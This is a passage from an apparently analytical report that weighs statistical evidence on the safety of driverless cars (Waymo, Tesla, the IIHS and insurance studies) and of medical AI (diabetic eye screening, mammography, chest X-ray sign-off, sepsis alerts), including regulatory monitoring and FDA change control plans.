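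The last adjustment is for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, while robotaxi companies must report every alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so the airbag reduction, also 82%, does not depend on an estimate of unreported crashes. Some of those crashes probably go unreported too, in which case the true reductions are slightly larger.

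If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other vehicles collide without touching it, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison with human drivers, because police records would not list an untouched human-driven car either. This treats both kinds of car alike, but it favours driverless cars if they cause such crashes more often than people do.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a car with no driver and no passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are similar. The effect is also too small to explain the result for serious injuries. Even if empty seats halved the expected number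 of serious-injury crashes to 29, the three that occurred would still be a 90% reduction.

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little between areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles, mostly because of differences in how people drive in the two cities or how police record crashes. Any error in a city's benchmark therefore has a large effect on the reduction calculated for that city.

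The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles impaired people drive. However, 30% of road deaths involve an alcohol-impaired driver. As a rough check, removing the same share of the 58 serious crashes leaves about 41, and Waymo's three would still be 93% fewer.

### What the record says about deaths

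Waymo says it does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But its category of serious injury or worse includes them, so at most three of the crashes it has counted were fatal.

At the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, its record would be about average. If none were, a fleet as deadly as the average driver would still have had a 6% chance of causing no deaths, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it covers freeways, country roads and heavy trucks, and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

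So the record does not yet show whether driverless cars have a higher or lower death rate than the national average. If Waymo's cars were half as deadly as that average, they would have to drive about 900 million miles in total before the data had an even chance of showing it. They would reach that total in about three more years at the pace reported in Waymo (2026), just over four million miles a week. A larger reduction would show up sooner, but a 20% reduction would take the billions of miles that RAND calculated.

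Meanwhile, Waymo relies on indirect arguments. Its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Its software also did well in the simulated replays of fatal crashes in Chandler. Both points make a lower death rate likely, but they do not rule out rare and lethal mistakes that human drivers would never make.

### Successive releases

Waymo updates its comparison every three months, and the main figures have barely changed. Waymo (2026) announced the first of the releases below in March.

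| Miles driven through | Total miles | Serious injury or worse | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Each release includes all the earlier miles, which hides recent changes. Subtracting the December figures from the June ones gives an approximate record for the newest 100.6 million miles. The result is approximate because Waymo recalculated the benchmark between the two releases and added Atlanta, where some of the driving may date from 2025.

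| Type of crash | First 170.7 million miles | Next 100.6 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 (38 expected) | 0 (20 expected) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 48 (278 expected) | 32 (159 expected) |
| Any reported injury | 122 (666 expected) | 61 (358 expected) |

Waymo's hundred million miles without a serious crash could be due to chance rather than improvement. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have been expected to have only 1.8 serious crashes over that distance, with a 17% chance of none. The count could also still rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

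Injury crashes fell from 0.71 to 0.61 per million miles, but the human benchmark also fell, so the reduction relative to that benchmark rose only from 82% to 83%. The reduction for crashes with airbag deployment fell from 83% to 80%. Chance could easily explain differences this small, so the figures show neither a general improvement nor a decline.

Waymo reasonably presents the steady figures as a success, because the reduction held while it joined up its Bay Area service and expanded into more complex settings such as airports. It had also driven enough in Atlanta for a statistically significant result there. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the transport institute UMTRI, said in Waymo's announcement that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. The software may also have improved while harder driving cancelled out the gain, but the totals can't show whether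 that happened.

The total might also stop falling because other drivers cause some of the crashes, and better software can't always prevent a person from running into the back of a stationary car. If other people made 100 of the 183 injury crashes unavoidable, eliminating all the rest would raise the reduction only from 82% to 90%. A count that ignores fault therefore becomes a poor measure of how fast the cars' learned components are improving, though it is still a fair measure of how much harm the cars are involved in.

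The totals also combine every version of the software and hardware that Waymo has used. Waymo points out that splitting the totals by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Anyone estimating the failure rate of the version now on the road has to assume that it is at least as good as its predecessors.

Raw crash counts can also make a safety record look worse than it is. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. The rate of more serious crashes there, those in which an airbag deployed, rose from 0.21 to 0.28 per million miles between the December and June data releases. The number of these crashes rose from 8 to 19 while mileage grew by 77%, so the higher rate could easily be chance, but it needs watching.

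### The insurers' study

Waymo produced all the comparisons described so far. The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

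IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers cleaned the crash records. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one after which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met their criteria.

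Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgements about which crashes to count add some uncertainty, but Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded about 140 crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

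The study also helps explain the rear-end collisions in Waymo's figures. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In most of the remaining crashes, therefore, another driver probably hit the Waymo car.

Results by city were less consistent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. If San Francisco's drivers report fewer minor crashes, the human rate there will look too low. Waymo reports a 90% lower rate in San Francisco, but only for injury crashes, which people report more often.

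TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, even though lidar and radar do not need light. Robotaxis may do more of their driving in the evening, but without mileage by hour, nobody can tell whether that explains the difference or whether they perform worse at night.

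The independent analysis relies on crash reports that Waymo wrote and mileage that it volunteered. Other companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for the 50 Cruise crashes or the 10 Zoox crashes that they judged reportable. They also warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. IIHS wants better federal data before it would trust the reporting system to monitor a large expansion.

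### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports, since a person whose car is damaged has a reason to file a claim whether a human or a computer was driving. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* compares claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re's records for human drivers, which cover more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

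According to HumanProgress, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26. Those are 88% and 92% fewer, but with only two injury claims, the reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 72% to 99%. Both injury claims were still open when the study came out. An earlier study over 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

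Waymo (2024) also compares its driverless cars with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. This is a harder test because many of those cars brake automatically in an emergency or warn drivers who leave their lane. Waymo reports 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for its own cars, so newer cars and their safety equipment account for only a small part of the difference.

These were liability claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible. The study therefore provides some evidence about fault, which Waymo's crash counts leave out. But Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the work as an unpaid partnership between Waymo and Swiss Re, so the study is less independent than the IIHS one. It also covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

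### Tesla's shorter record

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if that means no incidents at all, the distance is too short to show much. At the human crash rates Waymo uses as its benchmark, average drivers would have a 92% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a serious-injury crash, and a 24% chance of doing so without any injury crash.

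*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, tallied the crash reports that the company had filed with NHTSA. The reports list 24 crashes by driverless Teslas in nearly two million miles: three a month from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September, including one that put someone in hospital. Tesla had another 19 robotaxi crashes with a safety monitor in the car.

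Published figures for Tesla's driverless cars show crashes rising more slowly than mileage, although Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster. The cars had six to nine crashes in roughly their first 380,000 miles, or about 16 to 24 per million. Since then they have had 15 to 18 in about 1.6 million miles, or around 10 per million. Both rates are rough, and the drop may be partly due to chance.

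Those numbers can't be compared directly with the 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers, because companies report many minor bumps. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's new purpose-built robotaxi, that include hitting an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and a pothole at 5 miles per hour. If 22% of the 24 driverless crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS study, Tesla would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.8, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. Reporting rules also changed in 2025, so the 22% may no longer apply.

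A remote operator was steering in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. In four of those, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none in which a remote person was driving. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, which continues to drive itself.

Loynds repeats an observation that all five remote takeovers in Tesla's reports ended in a collision. Those reports cover only crashes, so successful takeovers don't appear in them and the observation proves little. The five crashes do show that this fallback can itself cause accidents, but estimating how often would require the total number of takeovers.

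### Failures the averages hide

A driverless car can break an important safety rule many times before anyone gets hurt. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company changed its software in late 2025 to stop this. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

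These violations affect the injury comparison only if the car hits someone. But the flashing lights on a school bus are there to make every driver stop, because children cross the road in front of it. A repair that doesn't work also breaks an assumption of the reliability growth models described earlier.

Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, so it also leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways after several drove into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from cars in closed freeway lanes, but it had not finished the repair. TechSpot links to a report that almost 3,900 robotaxis were recalled earlier in 2026 for driving into freeway construction zones.

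A second recall that November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the recall's software update on November 6. This was one of the rare combinations of ordinary events that give driving its heavy tail.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. A crash count includes this as a single event in a category where Waymo has done far better than human drivers. The count can't show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly past the school or braked sooner, so investigators have to reconstruct the crash to find out.

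Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road, but not incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, as one did during the San Francisco power cut.

A large average reduction in crashes can conceal a serious fault. Over four million miles a week, human drivers would have about 44 serious-injury crashes a year and Waymo's cars, at their rate to date, about two, a reduction of 95%. If the school-bus fault caused one child's death every year, which few people would accept, the reduction would still be about 92%.

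### The dispute over "safe enough"

Koopman argues that a lower average risk does not make a driverless car acceptably safe. The average can improve while danger shifts from passengers to pedestrians and others who never agreed to take part. Good statistics also don't excuse careless driving. A person who drives past a stopped school bus is not excused by twenty years without a crash, and Koopman would hold the company behind a computer driver to the same duty of care.

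Waymo's figures are somewhat reassuring about shifting risk, since injury crashes have fallen by at least 82% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. But the figures don't separately count children, wheelchair users or road workers, and those groups are small enough that a serious problem could go unnoticed in the totals. The argument about careless driving is harder to answer with any crash data.

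In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety officials, says that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In a statement that Smart Cities Dive also quotes, he says regulators should judge the cars on data from millions of miles instead of one viral video. Waymo argues against waiting for much safer cars, citing a RAND study in which releasing slightly safer ones early prevented more harm.

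The crash rate is the right measure for deciding whether replacing human drivers reduces harm overall, and there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do so on city streets. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular fault is tolerable, because a fleet can be much safer than the average driver and still have a defect that its maker could and should fix.

Not everyone accepts the average driver as the standard. Streetsblog USA says human driving is far too low a bar, and TechSpot notes that the average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo also uses the ideal-driver model from its crash replays for its own decisions, but it can't derive a crash rate from that model because no real population drives that way all the time.

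Waymo agrees that the crash comparison does not establish what is safe enough. It decides whether each software release is ready using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and later checks crash data to see whether this process works, so it does not rely on averages alone. However, Waymo approved software that drove into closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses, and these failures must count against the process if a low crash rate is taken as confirmation that it works.

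## What clinical trials and hospital use show

Driverless cars cover millions of miles between serious crashes, but medical tests go wrong so often, whether doctors or software read them, that researchers report errors as percentages of patients. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) checked X-rays from four Danish hospitals and found that the radiologists' reports had missed 12.8% of the abnormal ones. Earlier studies cited by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* found that eye specialists detected between 33% and 73% of cases of diabetic eye damage. The human benchmark is therefore often below one nine (90%), and a trial with a few hundred patients can show whether software beats it, but such a trial gives almost no evidence of whether the software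 has reached three or four nines (99.9% or 99.99%).

### Cases needed to show a low miss rate

As in the earlier screening example, only patients who have the disease count towards the rule of three. The table shows how many diseased patients a device must identify without a miss to support a claim with 95% confidence. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease, and the last two columns give the total number of patients needed for that range.

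| Claimed miss rate | Diseased patients needed | Total patients if 20% have disease | Total patients if 1% have disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 3 million |

A single miss raises the 300 in the first row to about 470. Researchers can reduce the totals by recruiting people who are likely to be ill (called enrichment) or by using archives of known cases. But archives tend to contain the cases that doctors found, which may be easier to detect than the ones they overlooked.

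The rarity of a condition also inflates the negative predictive value, the share of "clear" results that are correct. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 346 chest X-rays, four of which showed a collapsed lung. The software found three of the four and had a negative predictive value of 99.7%. A program that called every X-ray clear would have scored 98.8%. With only four cases, the software's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

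### A device that decides alone

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and decides, without a doctor, whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices.

Abràmoff and colleagues tested software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The developers had locked the software before the trial began, and ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded these images without relying on the software.

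Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR found 173 of them and missed 25. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% range 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7%. The sensitivity estimate exceeded the 85% target the researchers had discussed with the FDA, although the range extends below it. Even if the device had missed nobody, 198 cases would have supported only a claim of fewer than 1.5 misses per 100.

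Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less urgent. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers added a scan that measures swelling in the retina, the number with sight-threatening disease rose to 51, and IDx-DR had flagged 47 of them.

The device may have missed more cases than the trial recorded, because some results were incomplete. Forty people had no grade from the reading centre, and if the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The device also gave no result for the images of 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. Such abstention is safe only if the clinic refers those patients anyway. Counting the 10 as misses would lower the observed sensitivity from 87% to 83%.

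An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images, so the miss rate was about four times as high in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons. The laboratory's experts had graded the same flat images the software analyzed, so both could miss the same swelling. The clinic photographs were also of lower quality, and the trial recruited patients before anyone knew their diagnosis, which left less room for choosing clear-cut cases.

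In a later, larger evaluation, a competing system called EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases needing referral in 30,405 consecutive English screening episodes, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Approval trials have remained small. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three such trials of a newer system, AEYE-DS, with just over 1,200 patients in total. Even if all those patients had been ill and the device had missed none, the trials would support only the claim that its miss rate is below 0.25%.

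### Breast screening in a randomised trial

A randomised trial can show what happens to patients when a hospital changes its routine, whereas an accuracy study only compares software with a reference diagnosis. The largest such trial in breast screening is Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. This cut the number of readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

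The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Counting them reveals cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed, and that re-reading the images might miss too.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
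| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's preset standard for non-inferiority, which required ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a reduction of this size could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

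The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and means that the miss rate fell from 26.2% to 19.5%, an improvement of about an eighth of a nine. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if interval cancers stay the same. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers found with AI may have been caught in time at the next round anyway, or may never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could distinguish between these explanations.

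Several Swedish regions have already adopted the method. The trial is good evidence that the method does no worse than two radiologists and takes much less work, but the trial does not support leaving radiologists out.

### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Hospitals take more chest X-rays than any other image, and many show nothing wrong. Software that could safely report the clearest of these on its own would save radiologists a lot of time, so researchers have measured how often it would report an X-ray with urgent findings as normal.

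Plesner and colleagues used 1,961 X-rays, of which two specialists judged 1,231 abnormal. They set the software's threshold so that it missed 158 abnormal X-rays, the same number as the original radiology reports. Another radiologist then graded each miss without knowing who had made it, and counted it as critical if, for example, they would have telephoned the referring doctor at once. Although the total number of misses was the same, the software had 27 critical misses (2.2% of the abnormal X-rays) and the radiologists' reports had 14 (1.1%). Plesner told RSNA, in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), that radiologists probably do better because they take the patient's circumstances into account.

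The software matched the radiologists on critical misses once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. Stricter settings miss less but leave more work for people.

| Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays missed, of 1,231 | Normal X-rays signed off, of 730 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 |

The top row shows a sensitivity of 99.9%, but one miss in 1,231 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 0.4%. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same X-rays that they used to measure the result, so the system might do worse on new ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives ChestLink, a product designed for this job, a sensitivity of 99.8% on 617 critical X-rays, against 93.5% for radiologists. ChestLink missed one and the radiologists missed about 40, which is a large advantage,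 but one miss in 617 also leaves the true miss rate uncertain.

Those studies used old X-rays. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), by Storey, Chung and colleagues, reports a silent trial, in which another product read new X-rays at five British hospital sites for a year without its results affecting care. The software called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Experts reviewed those where it disagreed with the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses.

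The researchers report a miss rate of 0.05%, or about one in 2,000 of all X-rays. But the software signed off only a fifth of them as normal, so one in 400 of those was a significant miss. Among the roughly 30,000 X-rays labelled abnormal, the rate was about one in 1,000. The count of 31 misses excludes anything that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Labels were also a problem. A language-processing program had sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, and the researchers discarded 412 of the software's apparent misses, more than half the total, which they attributed to errors in that sorting. At this level of accuracy, a study's results depend almost as much on the quality of its labels as on the device.

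An earlier, smaller study, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), found that software had wrongly called 36 X-rays normal, none of which showed a clinically significant abnormality. But the software had signed off only about 935 X-rays. Even if it missed a significant abnormality in one of every 400 X-rays it signed off, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no such misses in a sample that size.

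Radiologists also overlook significant findings. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their finished reports, and radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, about one in every 700 X-rays. The true number is probably higher, because this method finds only what the software can detect.

An accurate AI tool may not help patients if the main delay is in a step it doesn't speed up. The LungIMPACT trial, run across five English hospital trusts, used AI to put abnormal X-rays at the front of the queue. Radiologists reported on those X-rays sooner, but UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says this did not significantly shorten the time to a lung cancer diagnosis.

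### A sepsis alarm in daily use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes software for electronic patient records, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model's first version before outside researchers tested it thoroughly.

A University of Michigan team tested a sepsis-prediction model in 2021, using data from more than 38,000 hospital stays. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not already received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

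Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction tool. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers had used clinical signs. Two competent teams can report different failure rates for the same software if they define failure differently.

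Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They compared the two versions by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same hospitals.

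At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis patients, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. It still took 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the study excluded people who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted, the share the model flagged falls to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of them on arrival, but the model did not help with them.

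Using the alerts could also inflate their measured accuracy, because the study counted someone as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to order both. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. They did not measure whether the model saves lives. The 2021 result remains relevant because, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

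### The clinician as a safeguard

Most medical AI only advises, and its makers rely on a clinician to reject bad advice. Like the doer and checker in a driverless car, this arrangement is weak if the checker tends to repeat the doer's mistakes. Clinicians can do this through automation bias, which means following a machine's advice against the evidence.

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

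A reviewer who corrects 45% of a program's errors lowers its error rate by a factor of 1.8, or about a quarter of a nine. One who corrects 20% adds only a tenth of a nine. An independent second reader would reduce errors far more. The experiment was artificial, since nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Clinicians who see an error only once in several hundred images could trust the program even more, though the experiment did not test that.

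There are hints of this in ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports a study of 18,680 X-rays in which AI shortened reading by an average of 1.5 seconds per X-ray, and only when the software had found nothing. Radiologists may have been right to spend less time on those X-rays, but these are also the ones where a second look matters most. A 2026 experiment described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* also found that AI made reading faster, but it did not improve diagnosis.

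A radiologist who records an opinion before seeing the software's answer can't be swayed by it. Software that checks finished reports, as in the study of 25,104 X-rays, therefore leaves the first reading independent. But reviewing the disagreements takes time. In that study, the software disagreed with 21% of the reports, and someone had to look through all 5,289 of them to find 35 relevant misses.

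### Records after approval

Once a device is in use, it is used on far more patients than any trial includes, so its record could in principle reveal much rarer failures. In practice, the records are poor. Unlike a car crash, which leaves damage that someone has to explain, a missed tumour may come to light two years later at another hospital, and nobody may connect it with the software.

Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 FDA-authorised AI devices covered by a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, in 182 separate recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. The recalls show that faulty devices get authorised, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody publishes how often each device is used. Some devices may also have no recalls only because nobody has checked them.

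Babic and colleagues (2025) studied adverse-event reports to the FDA for a similar number of devices and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing their safety. The system was designed for events such as a broken pump, and a hospital that follows a wrong but plausible answer from a device may never realise there is anything to report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, also expect such reports to be insufficient, because hospitals file so few about medical devices of any kind.

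Performance can also drift when patients, imaging equipment, diagnostic criteria or reporting standards change, according to Nash and colleagues. A change of equipment can sharply increase errors. In 2018 De Fauw and colleagues, from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, built a system that used eye scans to decide how urgently patients needed treatment. It was wrong on 5.5% of scans from the type of machine it had learned from, and on 46.6% from a different type. Retraining the part of the system that outlines the tissue reduced the error rate on the second type to 3.4%. This was easy once the team knew of the problem, but a hospital that bought a new scanner without testing the system on it would not have known.

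Errors concentrated in one group of patients are harder to notice. The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but probably only about 56 of its 231 Black participants were ill, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than ten percentage points. Tests also failed more often in people with a clouded or ungradable lens, who made up 48% of those without complete results and 10% of the rest. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software for reading chest X-rays was less sensitive for ethnic minorities.

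Without the radiologist, hospitals also lose their usual way of finding errors, which is to compare one reader's reports with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that software has signed off. If one signed-off X-ray in 400 contains a significant miss, radiologists would need to re-read roughly 3,700 to have a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled. That is about 30% of the X-rays that the software in the silent trial called normal at five sites in a year.

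### Updating an approved device

Retraining can correct drift, but changes to an approved device often need a new application to the regulator. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and assess their effects. A plan might let a company retrain its software for a new scanner, provided the new version passes a stated test. The guidance covers all three main routes to the American market, including the one for devices that resemble an existing product. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*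 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that it also contains a flowchart and worked scenarios showing when a change still requires a new application.

The guidance is not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a company may skip the extra application only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

The protection a plan gives depends on the test it specifies. Suppose a new version must detect the disease in at least 85% of 200 ill patients. A version whose true sensitivity is 83% has about a one in four chance of passing. If the company tries five such versions, each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four. If a plan allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance can also fall by five points over five updates, so the plan should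 compare every version with the original device.

The FDA's guidance on monitoring devices after release is less settled than its guidance on changing them. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring in use. The head of its device centre has said the agency plans to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reports, and the FDA has put that document on its agenda's "B-list", the lower of two priority levels. The agency has also asked the public how to measure performance in real clinical use and which data to collect, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

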